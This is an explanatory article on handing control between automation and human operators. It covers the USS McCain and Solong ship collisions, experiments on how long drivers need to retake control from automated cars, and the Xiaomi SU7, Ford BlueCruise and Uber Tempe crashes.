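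The officer of the deck, who was responsible for the ship's safe navigation, told him to skip that step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. But it had switched to computer-assisted steering when control moved to the lee helm. Her mistake was mode confusion, in addition to the crew's confusion about which station had control.

Accounts differ on whether anybody on the bridge pressed the button later. Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* says nobody did. According to Miller and colleagues, a sailor pressed it just after aft steering had gained control. The sailor meant to send control aft, but instead took it away from aft steering. The US Navy's entry for 05:23:16 records the helm taking control in backup manual mode, which fits the second account, although the entry doesn't mention the button.

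The records also do not show who first moved the steering. Video footage shows the station and the mode changing at 05:20:39. The NTSB thought someone had probably taken control from the lee helm without any action at the helm. But the helmsman, the lee helmsman and their supervisor, the boatswain's mate, all denied touching anything that could have transferred the steering. Investigators ruled out a malfunction, partly because the system's logs showed none, and inferred that one of the sailors had done it.

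### Design against seamanship

The US Navy focused mainly on the captain and crew. Three senior officers had advised Sanchez to bring a larger, more specialised team to the bridge before entering the strait. He scheduled that team for 06:00, partly to give his sailors another hour of rest. Nobody sounded the five short blasts that warn of danger, called the Alnic by radio, or questioned the helmsman's report. The shaft speed displays were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge, but nobody noticed the mismatch for more than a minute.

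These criticisms would apply even if the steering had really failed, because the crew would still have needed to warn the tanker, which was less than 600 yards away, and slow both propellers together. Good seamanship gives some protection against failures that no designer foresaw, but the McCain's crew had little of it that morning.

They also knew little about the system, because of gaps in training and documentation. The helmsman had joined the Navy in February and had steered the ship alone only six times. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate were on loan from a cruiser with different controls. None of them had to demonstrate a transfer of steering or thrust to qualify on the McCain. The chief petty officer responsible for their training had received at most an hour of instruction, and the senior officer in charge of training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between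 consoles. The ship's written procedures left this out, and the technical manual did not explain how to link the throttles. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged 4.9 hours of sleep in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman reported that he had not slept that night.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and procedures. It listed the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor. It also found that the touch-screen design made operator errors more likely, but did not include this in the probable cause. Singapore's investigators, whose findings Professional Mariner published, likewise described confusion over which station controlled the steering.

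The Navy's instructions after the collision make it hard to accept a Navy spokesman's statement to Miller and colleagues that the navigation system had not played a major role. The instructions warned every destroyer of the "potential for inadvertent transfer of control or loss of awareness of control location" and required captains to split steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the system, which is what Sanchez had ordered. His order was therefore reasonable, though he gave it too late and too close to other ships. The Navy charged him with homicide, then dropped the charge, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

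The design of the steering controls deserves more weight than the Navy gave it. People from the most junior sailor to the captain misunderstood the controls, and closer supervision would have helped only if the supervisors had understood them. But destroyers had used the system for years without a major accident, so the design alone does not explain this collision.

### The return of physical throttles

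In August 2019 the Navy said it would fit physical throttles to every destroyer of the McCain's class that had touch-screen ones. Sailors had overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls in surveys, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's ship programmes, called the existing controls "overly complex".

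The Navy planned the first installation for summer 2020 and expected to refit 32 existing destroyers over about seven years. The work was far from finished in May 2023, when sailors from the USS Fitzgerald practised on the new version ashore because their ship did not yet have it, as the military news service DVIDS reported in *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*.

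Physical throttles address the mismatch between the propellers, because a sailor can feel each lever's position and see whether the two match. The NTSB noted this advantage in a passage quoted by Task & Purpose, a military news site. But the collision began when steering control moved to another station, which physical throttles don't prevent. To address that, the NTSB recommended computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, written procedures for every transfer between bridge stations, and a qualification test in which sailors carry out the transfers.

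Merchant vessels have similar accidents. In October 2024, a ferry in Québec hit a wharf after a failed transfer of engine control between bridge stations (The Maritime Executive, *Failed Control Transfer Caused Ferry to Hit Dock, Injuring Two*).

### Solong: did the captain believe he had left autopilot?

On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong ran into the Stena Immaculate, a tanker anchored off England's Humber Estuary with a cargo of aviation fuel. Mark Pernia, a member of the Solong's crew, died. According to the *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2025) by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), the Solong held a heading of roughly 150 degrees from about 01:30, with one slight deviation at 03:45, until it struck the tanker at 09:47 at about 16 knots.

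The captain, Vladimir Motin, had been alone on watch since 07:00, far longer than Bainbridge's half-hour limit for attentive monitoring. In its later annual report, MAIB calls for a radical rethink of the role of human watchkeepers, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

MAIB's interim report does not mention the autopilot. The evidence about it comes from Motin's trial in London, where he was convicted of gross negligence manslaughter. He had told police that he tried to take manual control one mile from the tanker but the autopilot did not disengage, according to the BBC's *North Sea crash captain denies falling asleep*. At 16 knots, one mile left him between three and four minutes, about as long as the McCain's crew had. In court he said that he had pressed the wrong button and that restarting the steering gear had no effect, according to Radio Royal's *Sea captain found guilty of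 killing crew member in North Sea collision*.

The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Ruling on Factual Basis for Sentence* (2026) gives his explanation in more detail. He looked at the autopilot's heading control, did not see its tiny green light and concluded that the autopilot was off. He then saw that the upper of the two main steering buttons was lit. Its sticker showed a robot's head, for autopilot, but he said he took it for a smiley face and thought it meant manual steering. Another captain of the Solong had added the stickers because the original lettering had worn away.

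If Motin's account is true, the autopilot was steering while he thought he was. Restarting the steering gear would then have been as useless as the McCain crew's switch to reserve units, because the gear was working. He also told jurors he had heard of a steering problem on a sister ship days earlier (Pennink, 2026, *Ship captain in fatal crash near Humber Estuary tells of steering problem*). Hearing of it might have led him to suspect a fault.

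There are strong reasons for doubt. Motin had been the Solong's captain for about 15 years, and the judge was sure that the other captain had shown him the stickers and explained them in April 2024. The prosecutor argued that the rudder was working and that a wrong press would have been "blindingly obvious", according to BBC's *Ship crash captain 'was at fault', trial told*. Motin had also switched off the alarm that checks that someone is keeping watch on the bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *Solong's Captain Defends Actions, Suggests Steering Problems*. He denied falling asleep.

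Prosecutors relied on the Solong's voyage data recorder, CCTV and audio recordings from the ships, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Sentencing Remarks* (2026) also describe thermal-camera footage from a third ship, synchronised with sound from both ships' recorders. The steady heading shows that the Solong did not turn away. By itself, it does not show whether the captain pressed the wrong button or none at all, since the autopilot would have held the course in either case. A log of every press on the steering buttons would directly test a captain's claim to have pressed the wrong one.

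## How long drivers need to take back control: experiments and a 2025 crash in China

By his own account, the Solong's captain had three to four minutes to discover that the autopilot was still steering, whereas a driver on a motorway has seconds. Researchers have published well over a hundred experiments on how long drivers need to take back control, most of them since 2015, and the average times they report range from under one second to almost twenty.

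The experiments compare takeover time with the time budget. Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate action on the wheel or pedals. The time budget runs from the request to the moment when the driver must be in control to avoid harm. A driver who takes longer than the budget will crash unless something else intervenes. Even a driver who responds within the budget may crash, because the car still has to slow down or change lanes.

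### A standard takeover experiment

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, ran an experiment that many later studies resemble. Each of 32 BMW employees sat in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h along a three-lane motorway. The researchers told the drivers that the automation was flawless and that they didn't need to watch it unless it asked them to take over. To keep the drivers' eyes off the road, the researchers gave them a visual task with a running score, which half did on a handheld tablet and the others did in the centre console.

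After about 14 minutes the car in front swerved and revealed an accident blocking the lane. At the same moment a tone sounded and an icon appeared on the instrument panel. Half of the drivers were then 5 seconds from a collision and half were 7 seconds from one. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty, though they had to look to know that. Another 17 people drove the same road by hand and met the same accident without a warning.

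Gold and colleagues counted a driver as taking over only once they had turned the steering wheel at least 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal at least 10% of its travel, because people can nudge either one without meaning to. Several later studies adopted these thresholds.

| Average result | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
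| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration for manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Peak acceleration combines braking and cornering, and shows how close the car came to the limit of its tyres' grip. Drivers with less time acted sooner but braked more and used their mirrors less. Two drivers in the 5-second group swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in each group looked over their shoulder, so drivers in either group could have hit a car in their blind spot.

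After Gold and colleagues excluded drivers who noticed the accident early, only 15 remained with the shorter budget and 13 with the longer one, so the difference in peak acceleration between those two groups could easily be chance. The difference from manual drivers is clearer. Even with 7 seconds, drivers returning from automation put about three times as much force through the tyres as manual drivers did. A 7-second budget later became common in other experiments, but Gold and colleagues never showed that it was enough.

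### What the averages cover

Many handovers are not emergencies. A driver approaching a motorway exit, for example, may have a minute to take over. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator without time pressure. The drivers either watched the system or read a newspaper until it asked them to take over. Those reading a newspaper responded more slowly, and their times varied more. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that, depending on the task, drivers without time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under time pressure in other studies.

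The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' conclusion that designers should consider the whole range of takeover times as well as the average. A system designed for the average driver fails a large part of the driving population, because a few drivers take much longer than the rest.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) contains the largest set of results, with 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The longest came from an experiment that used a 60-second countdown as the takeover request, so those drivers had no reason to hurry.

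That outlier fits one of the clearest patterns in the data. In experiments that compared a long time budget with a short one, drivers given the longer budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to motivation, saying that people with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they act. Takeover time alone therefore doesn't measure what drivers are capable of, since a careful driver may take longer than one in trouble.

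### What slows drivers down

Zhang and colleagues found that using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time, while a hands-free visual task added only 0.29 seconds. Purely mental or auditory tasks had no consistent effect. Handheld devices slow takeovers partly because the driver has to put the device down and move both arms to the wheel. Closing the eyes beforehand added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this.

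More recent work also suggests that conversation and mental arithmetic are not the main problem. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had drivers respond to a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle while they did nothing else, held a conversation or performed a memory task. The type of hazard made the biggest difference, with longer and more variable manoeuvres for the pedestrian, while the tasks had smaller effects on how people handled the car. Mental load can still increase the risk of a crash. In a 2025 experiment at Delft University of Technology, described below, a harder memory task brought drivers closer to a collision, although it did not make them brake or steer significantly more sharply.

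Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were a full second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and about half a second faster when they could see the request coming. Merat, Jamson and Lai (2014), in *Transition to manual*, likewise found that drivers resumed control better when they expected the automation to switch off. The published averages may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary driving. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people drove under several conditions, and many of them took over repeatedly within an hour. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for months has had no such practice.

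Takeover time is also undefined when there is no request. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied automated lane keeping that fails without an alert, so the driver has to notice the car drifting. How soon drivers steered depended on the severity of the failure and their mental load. A slow drift leaves more time but is harder to notice. In *Tunneled In* (2017), 30 people were playing a game on a tablet when the simulator abruptly dropped automated control 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a curve. The study found that drivers with active secondary tasks need more time to take over.

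### Touching the wheel is not regaining control

Researchers disagree about when manual driving begins. Some measure the time until a hand reaches the wheel or presses the button that ends automation, others the time until the driver first steers or brakes on purpose. The choice affects how much the measured time varies between situations. The time people need to get their hands and feet into position changes little, probably because it is largely a reflex, but the time they need to understand the road and choose an action varies much more.

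Drivers need more time to regain steady control after their first deliberate action. In a paper for a vehicle safety conference, Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers need about 15 seconds to take back control of a highly automated car, and up to 40 before they are driving it steadily. Zhang's average of 2.72 seconds is shorter because it measures an earlier event. For most of the time between the two events, a log would record the driver as in control while the car wandered in its lane.

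Drivers can react quickly and still drive badly, as Gold's drivers did when they braked hard instead of changing lanes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore measured safety margins, braking and sideways movement as well as speed of response in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*. Their experiment, which added a puff of peppermint to the usual sound, is too small to rank the designs, with 33 usable trials from 18 people. But it shows that a log of warnings can't establish whether drivers noticed them. A log of release times would record a warning in all 21 trials where an experimenter released the scent with the sound or three seconds before it. Drivers later reported smelling it in 8 of the 13 trials with simultaneous release and 2 of the 8 with early release.

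One remedy is to ask drivers to take over before a hazard arises. Pipkorn and colleagues (2022) found in *It's about time!* that earlier takeover requests led to safer responses to a conflict on the road. By the time the conflict arose, these drivers had already taken control and clearly understood that they had to deal with it.

### How much time is enough

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles from 2010 to 2025 to find out how long a time budget drivers should get for taking back control. It examined how long drivers take, how long experimenters had given them, and how well the takeovers went.

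Their central idea is the takeover buffer, the extra time a designer adds to the takeover time the system expects:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

Earlier researchers calculated the buffer afterwards, by subtracting the takeover time from the time budget. Liang and colleagues want the designer to set it in advance. It has to be long enough to cover the manoeuvre, allow for errors in the prediction and reduce the driver's stress.

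Across ten experiments that recommended a budget, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds. On these figures, the buffer should be more than twice as long as the takeover time, for a total budget of nearly 9 seconds. A system should therefore allow more time than an average driver needs to react.

The 6-second average depends heavily on which budgets the experimenters chose to test. The review lists eleven experiments with recommended budgets, ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. In six of them the recommended budget was the longest one tested, and two more tested only a single budget. An experiment that compares 4 and 7 seconds can show that 7 is better, but not whether 9 would be better still. The research teams also used different measures of success. One team wanted takeovers that were both safe and efficient and accepted 10 seconds, while another asked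 elderly drivers which budget they preferred, and they chose 45 seconds over 15.

Liang and colleagues conclude that no single fixed time budget suits all drivers and situations. Too short a budget leads to panicked manoeuvres and collisions. A very long one adds little safety, and drivers may ignore an early request because they take it for a false alarm. They draw this relationship as an upside-down U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then decline gently. The curve is a hypothesis, and they describe the experiments needed to put numbers on it.

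#### Adaptive time budgets

If no fixed budget suits everyone, a car could estimate how long this driver will need in this traffic and request the takeover that far in advance. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested part of this idea at Delft with 57 drivers aged 18 to 72. Each completed nine takeovers at 100 km/h, in three densities of traffic and with three levels of memory task, always with 7 seconds before a collision. In heavier traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to crashing. Driving was safest and drivers were most satisfied with buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds.

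Every driver in this experiment had the same 7 seconds, so a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds means that the driver had taken over within 1 to 2 seconds. Takeovers with an early first action went better, but giving slow drivers a longer buffer might not produce the same improvement, because slow drivers may differ in other ways. A direct test would randomly assign drivers different amounts of time to take over.

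Adaptive budgets also depend on predictions that a car may be unable to make. Before issuing the request, the car has to estimate the takeover time from signals such as where the driver is looking and whether their hands are free. It also has to detect the hazard early enough to choose when to ask, which it cannot do when there is a queue beyond a bend or a lorry's load falls onto the road. Adaptation is more promising for limits that a car can foresee from a map, such as the end of a motorway. Even with adaptive budgets, regulators who set a legal minimum time have to choose a number.

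### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected used a real car. In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared a simulator with a real car. The 26 drivers in the simulator took a median of 4.56 seconds to resume control, and the slowest response took 25.75 seconds. The 12 who drove a Tesla Model S on the M40 and M42 motorways in England took a median of 3.08 seconds, and the slowest response took 15.41 seconds.

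The road drivers may have been faster because the risk was real, but they also differed from the simulator drivers in other ways. They had all taken extra driver training for insurance purposes, a safety driver sat beside them, and the experimenters had reminded them to monitor the Autopilot's status. They could end automated driving by braking or steering, whereas the simulator drivers had to press a button on a central screen. In both settings, requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, far more often than in normal use.

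Eriksson and colleagues found strong correlations between simulator and road times and concluded that simulators are a good guide to relative differences. This conclusion is less secure than it sounds because they sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest before correlating them, and two lists sorted this way will nearly always correlate strongly. The correlations show only that the two distributions have similar shapes, with most responses bunched together and a few very slow ones. A change that slows drivers in the simulator could still slow them by a very different proportion on the road.

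Takeover times were even shorter in records from test vehicles on public roads. The Delft review cites 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Google reported 0.84 seconds for its own test drivers, but they were professionals paid to watch for failures.

Simulators probably exaggerate takeover times because nobody in them fears being hurt. In other ways they make drivers look better than they would on the road, because participants know the experiment is about automation, have usually practised, and have been sitting there for minutes rather than hours. Zhang and colleagues trust simulators more for the direction of an effect than for its size. That seems right. Holding a phone will slow drivers on a real road too, but the 1.33-second figure should not be applied there.

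### A worked example: 10 seconds at 130 km/h

Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request. At 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), a common motorway limit in Europe, a car would travel 361 metres in that time, including 98 metres during an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. If the driver had 7 seconds, the car would travel 253 metres. To give the driver the full time allowed before the car reaches a hazard that is not on a map, the sensors have to recognise the hazard from at least the distance the car travels in that time.

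The share of drivers who would miss the 7-second budget depends on how response times are distributed. Most are short and a few are much longer, so a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a reasonable assumption. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was typically 1.123 times the median in studies that reported both. For a log-normal curve, this ratio determines the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, which is √(2 ln 1.123), or 0.48. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, the median is 2.42 seconds.

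On this curve, 7 seconds is (ln 7 − ln 2.42) / 0.48, or about 2.2, standard deviations above the middle, so about 1.4% of drivers would not have touched the controls by then. But a driver who first acted at 6.9 seconds would also crash. One experiment in the Delft review found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a set rate. On that basis, drivers given 7 seconds would have to act within 3 seconds of the request.

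| Assumed average takeover time | No action within 7 seconds | Too late to leave a 4-second buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s (all experiments) | 1.4% | 33% |
| 3.61 s (drivers holding a device) | 5% | 56% |

These percentages illustrate the method and are not forecasts. Drivers who see a collision coming hurry, and some would manage with a shorter buffer. Experiments also reveal least about the tail of the curve. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to decide which time budget is safe, because the drivers who crash may be extreme cases, such as someone asleep.

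#### Why study averages hide slow drivers

Zhang's 520 figures are averages, each from a group of drivers, though both papers by the Delft team describe them as individual takeovers. Averaging hides the slowest drivers, who matter most. If 24 drivers take over in 2.5 seconds each and one takes 12, the average is only 2.88 seconds.

The spread across all drivers combines the differences between study averages with the differences between drivers within each study. The published range of averages includes very little of the second. Zhang's averages have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and the log-normal curve above implies a standard deviation of 1.39 seconds between drivers in the same conditions. Variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(1.45² + 1.39²), or about 2.0 seconds. A log-normal curve with the same mean and this wider spread puts 3.9% of drivers beyond 7 seconds,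 nearly three times the earlier estimate.

Even that may be too low, because average takeover times leave out the participants who never respond and so have no time to record.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash of 29 March 2025

Late on 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, eastern China, and caught fire. The three young women in it died. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the road and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 system for motorways.

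Three days later Xiaomi published a timeline taken from the car's data.

| Time | Event in Xiaomi's timeline | Who was acting |
|---|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Navigate on Autopilot engages; speed 116 km/h | System |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert | System |
| 22:36:48 | Alert to hold the wheel | System |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the system starts to slow the car | System |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over; wheel 22° left, brake pedal at 31% | Driver |
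| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1° right, brake pedal at 38% | Driver |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier; last confirmed speed 97 km/h | Driver |
| 22:44:28 | Automatic emergency call | No one |

According to the timeline, which gives only whole seconds, the driver had 2 to 4 seconds between the warning and the impact. The car covered 32 metres a second at 116 km/h and 27 at 97 km/h. At the average of those speeds, the warning came about 60 to 120 metres before the barrier. After the driver took over, she had 1 to 3 seconds and 30 to 90 metres left.

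Hard braking on a dry road, at about 8 m/s², stops a car travelling at 116 km/h in 65 metres. If the driver had braked fully one second after the warning, she would have needed 97 metres, which she had only if the true interval was near the top of the range. Level 2 drivers in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected took 2.14 seconds on average. With that delay, she would have needed 134 metres and hit the barrier even with a 4-second warning. Every time budget that researchers have recommended is longer than the one she had.

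She had taken over about a second after the warning by the thresholds that Gold and colleagues used, with her steering past 2 degrees and her braking past 10%. An experiment that measured only takeover time would count this as an excellent result. Her quick takeover also meant that the last seconds before the crash were recorded under "driver". A reader who sees that she had taken over before the impact may conclude that the handover worked and the driver then failed. That conclusion is unfair given the distances, because there was little anyone could have done by the time the system gave up control.

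The case against the driver is that a Level 2 driver should have been looking for roadworks without waiting for a warning, and that the car had already alerted her twice about her attention. But the later alert came more than seven minutes before the crash, too early to establish where she was looking at 22:44.

#### What the timeline leaves unproved

Xiaomi selected and published these entries while it faced possible liability for the crash. There is no particular reason to think they are false, and the company said it had given the data to the police. But outsiders could not examine the full record, and the published entries omit several things that matter for the handover.

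The most important fact missing from the timeline is when the car first detected the roadworks. If its cameras picked up cones or signs several seconds before 22:44:24, the system warned too late. Otherwise, the failure was in detection, and a better warning would not have helped. The timeline also does not show when the driver heard or understood the warning. She may have reacted to seeing the barrier instead, in which case the one-second takeover time does not measure her response to the alert.

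Her intentions are equally uncertain. She could have steered 22 degrees to the left to follow the diversion or because she was startled. The 38% figure is the pedal position, not the braking force, so it doesn't show how hard the car was slowing or how much of the slowing was due to the system. The entries are one second apart and the whole sequence lasted perhaps three seconds, so the order of events within each second is unknown. An investigator would want the original data at full resolution, the camera video, and the data from the event data recorder, which Chinese rules require in new passenger cars. The recorder could provide an independent check of the final speeds and pedal positions.

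Xiaomi also said that the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. The driver's attention was therefore the main safeguard at the roadworks, but the system's warning left her almost no time to act.

In the clearest official action since the crash, China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced on 19 September 2025 that Xiaomi would recall 116,887 SU7 cars and correct them with a software update. According to the recall notice, the motorway assistance system might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle extreme situations, which raised the risk of a collision if the driver did not step in promptly. The notice supports the view that the system had a weakness of the kind the crash suggests, but it does not establish that this weakness caused the three deaths. When the regulator announced the recall, almost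 six months after the crash, the police had not published a conclusion about the cause.

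## Ford BlueCruise: two crashes in which nobody braked

The driver of the Xiaomi SU7 got a late warning and braked. In two American crashes a year earlier, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the car hit a stationary vehicle at motorway speed. Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes.

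At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, following directions to a charging station. His car hit a stationary Honda CR-V in the centre lane at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped there. The road was straight and lit, and an attentive driver could have seen the Honda from 400 metres away, about 12 seconds before reaching it at that speed.

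At 3:16 am on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Hyundai Elantra had stopped in the left lane behind a broken-down Toyota Prius. Her car hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone and killed the drivers of the Elantra and the Prius, one of whom was standing in the road while the other was getting out. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date as of March 2026, according to an AP report in Newsday.

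Neither car issued a takeover request. As Level 2 drivers, both had to notice for themselves anything that BlueCruise missed.

### What BlueCruise left to the driver

BlueCruise combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for slower traffic ahead. The hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph on approved motorways for which the car has detailed maps. A second mode, which requires hands on the wheel, works at up to 113 mph on most roads with suitable lane markings.

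Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles, which Ford defines as those the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this limit because, at long range, the sensors can mistake a road sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard without cause endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but left out the 65 mph limit. Both crashes happened between 65 and 80 mph, where a driver could use the hands-free mode without knowing that the cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle.

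Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, might still have braked, but it does so only if the radar and camera together reach a confidence of five on a scale from zero to five. According to data from the Philadelphia car, two seconds before impact the system was tracking a moving car, probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved round the stopped vehicles. It then registered nothing for about a second. It detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 metres away, with a confidence of zero. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect the current generation of such systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed.

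Drivers could also switch emergency braking off until they next started the car, and BlueCruise would still run. Neither driver had done so, but the option lets drivers remove a safeguard when they may be paying less attention than usual.

BlueCruise also did not have to keep to the speed limit. An optional function, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, reads the limit from signs and maps, but drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph more. The NTSB inferred that this function was off in Philadelphia, because the car's 72 mph was more than 20 mph above the 45 mph roadworks limit. That inference assumes the camera had read the roadworks signs. If it had not, the function could have used the usual 55 mph limit still on the car's map, which would have allowed 75 mph. The car recorded neither the function's status nor the limit it had detected, so the data cannot confirm whether the function was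 on. Even if it had been on and the signs had been read correctly, the driver could have travelled at 65 mph.

#### Tempe, 2018: braking withheld for one second

Uber made a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards in a self-driving test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A human operator sat at the wheel to supervise. According to the NTSB's 2019 report on that crash, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it withheld hard braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent needless emergency stops and counted on the operator to act in the meantime, but the software did not alert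 the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had spent much of the trip glancing down at a phone streaming a television show. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

### The attention timer

In a car with BlueCruise, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, the instrument display shows a message and a chime sounds. (If the driver is already looking at that display, the message comes first and the chime 3 seconds later.) If the driver still doesn't look up, there is a continuous sound and a vibration, and then the car slows to 10 km/h or stops. But a forward glance of only 0.2 seconds normally resets the timer to zero.

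A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, look at the road for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this for the whole journey without setting off an alert. Their eyes would be off the road 96% of the time (4.8 ÷ 5). At 74.7 mph, or 33.4 metres per second, the car would travel 160 metres during each look away. The bend and crest in Philadelphia limited the clear view of the Elantra to about 160 metres, so the car could have covered that whole distance during one permitted look away. Hardly anyone would drive in exactly this way, but it is the least attention needed to avoid an alert.

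The reset is also shorter than the time people need to recognise danger. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2019), which the NTSB cites, younger viewers needed about 0.25 seconds of driving footage to spot a hazard 80% of the time, and older viewers needed about 0.45 seconds. Hazards appeared in half of those clips, so the viewers were expecting them. When Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) put hazards in only 1% of clips, which is closer to ordinary driving, viewers who saw the footage briefly missed 57% of them.

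#### The recorded glances in San Antonio

The San Antonio driver's glances were less extreme than those in the 96% case, but the timer had the same weakness. BlueCruise steered and held the speed throughout the period below. The distances assume a constant 74.7 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver was looking | Alert | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Away from the road for the previous 5 or 8 seconds | Message and chime | About 970 m |
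| 8 | Away from the road for the previous 5 or 8 seconds | Message and chime | 267 m |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | None | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | None | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | None | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | None | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | None | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | None | 7 m |

In the last five seconds he looked at the road for only one second in total, yet the monitoring system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. His looks at the screen took up most of that time, but each was shorter than the 2-second maximum that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, recommends for in-car devices.

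Hard braking from this speed takes about 70 metres, plus 33 metres for each second of reaction time. The glance that began 120 metres from the Honda was therefore about his last chance to stop, and he would have had to react very quickly. At the 8-second alert, the Honda was 267 metres ahead and within his line of sight. The alerts did not escalate, so he must have looked up, but he did not notice that the Honda was stationary, or that it was there at all. He told police that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all".

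The NTSB says the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. This is too high, because most of the look that triggered the first alert happened before those 30 seconds. The recorded looks away add up to 10 to 13 seconds of the last 30, and the NTSB's total fits a period of about 35 seconds. He may also have looked away at times the data do not cover.

To earn a top rating from the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, a car must alert a driver who looks away for more than 3 seconds, or for a total of 10 seconds within 30. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. Under the 3-second rule, the alert at 8 seconds would have come 2 to 5 seconds earlier. The published data do not show whether the driver looked at the road for 2 seconds between the two alerts, so it is unclear whether the 10-second rule would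 have added another.

A stricter timer might not have saved the Honda driver, because the Ford driver had received two alerts in half a minute and gone back to the screen after both. The 2-second reset seems more promising, since a driver who has to watch the road for two seconds might notice that the car ahead is not moving.

### The phone in Philadelphia

In the last five seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the car's system recorded the driver's gaze on the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. The only photograph it took, two seconds before impact, shows her left hand near the top of the steering wheel, holding a dark object with a straight edge. The NTSB thought the object was probably a phone.

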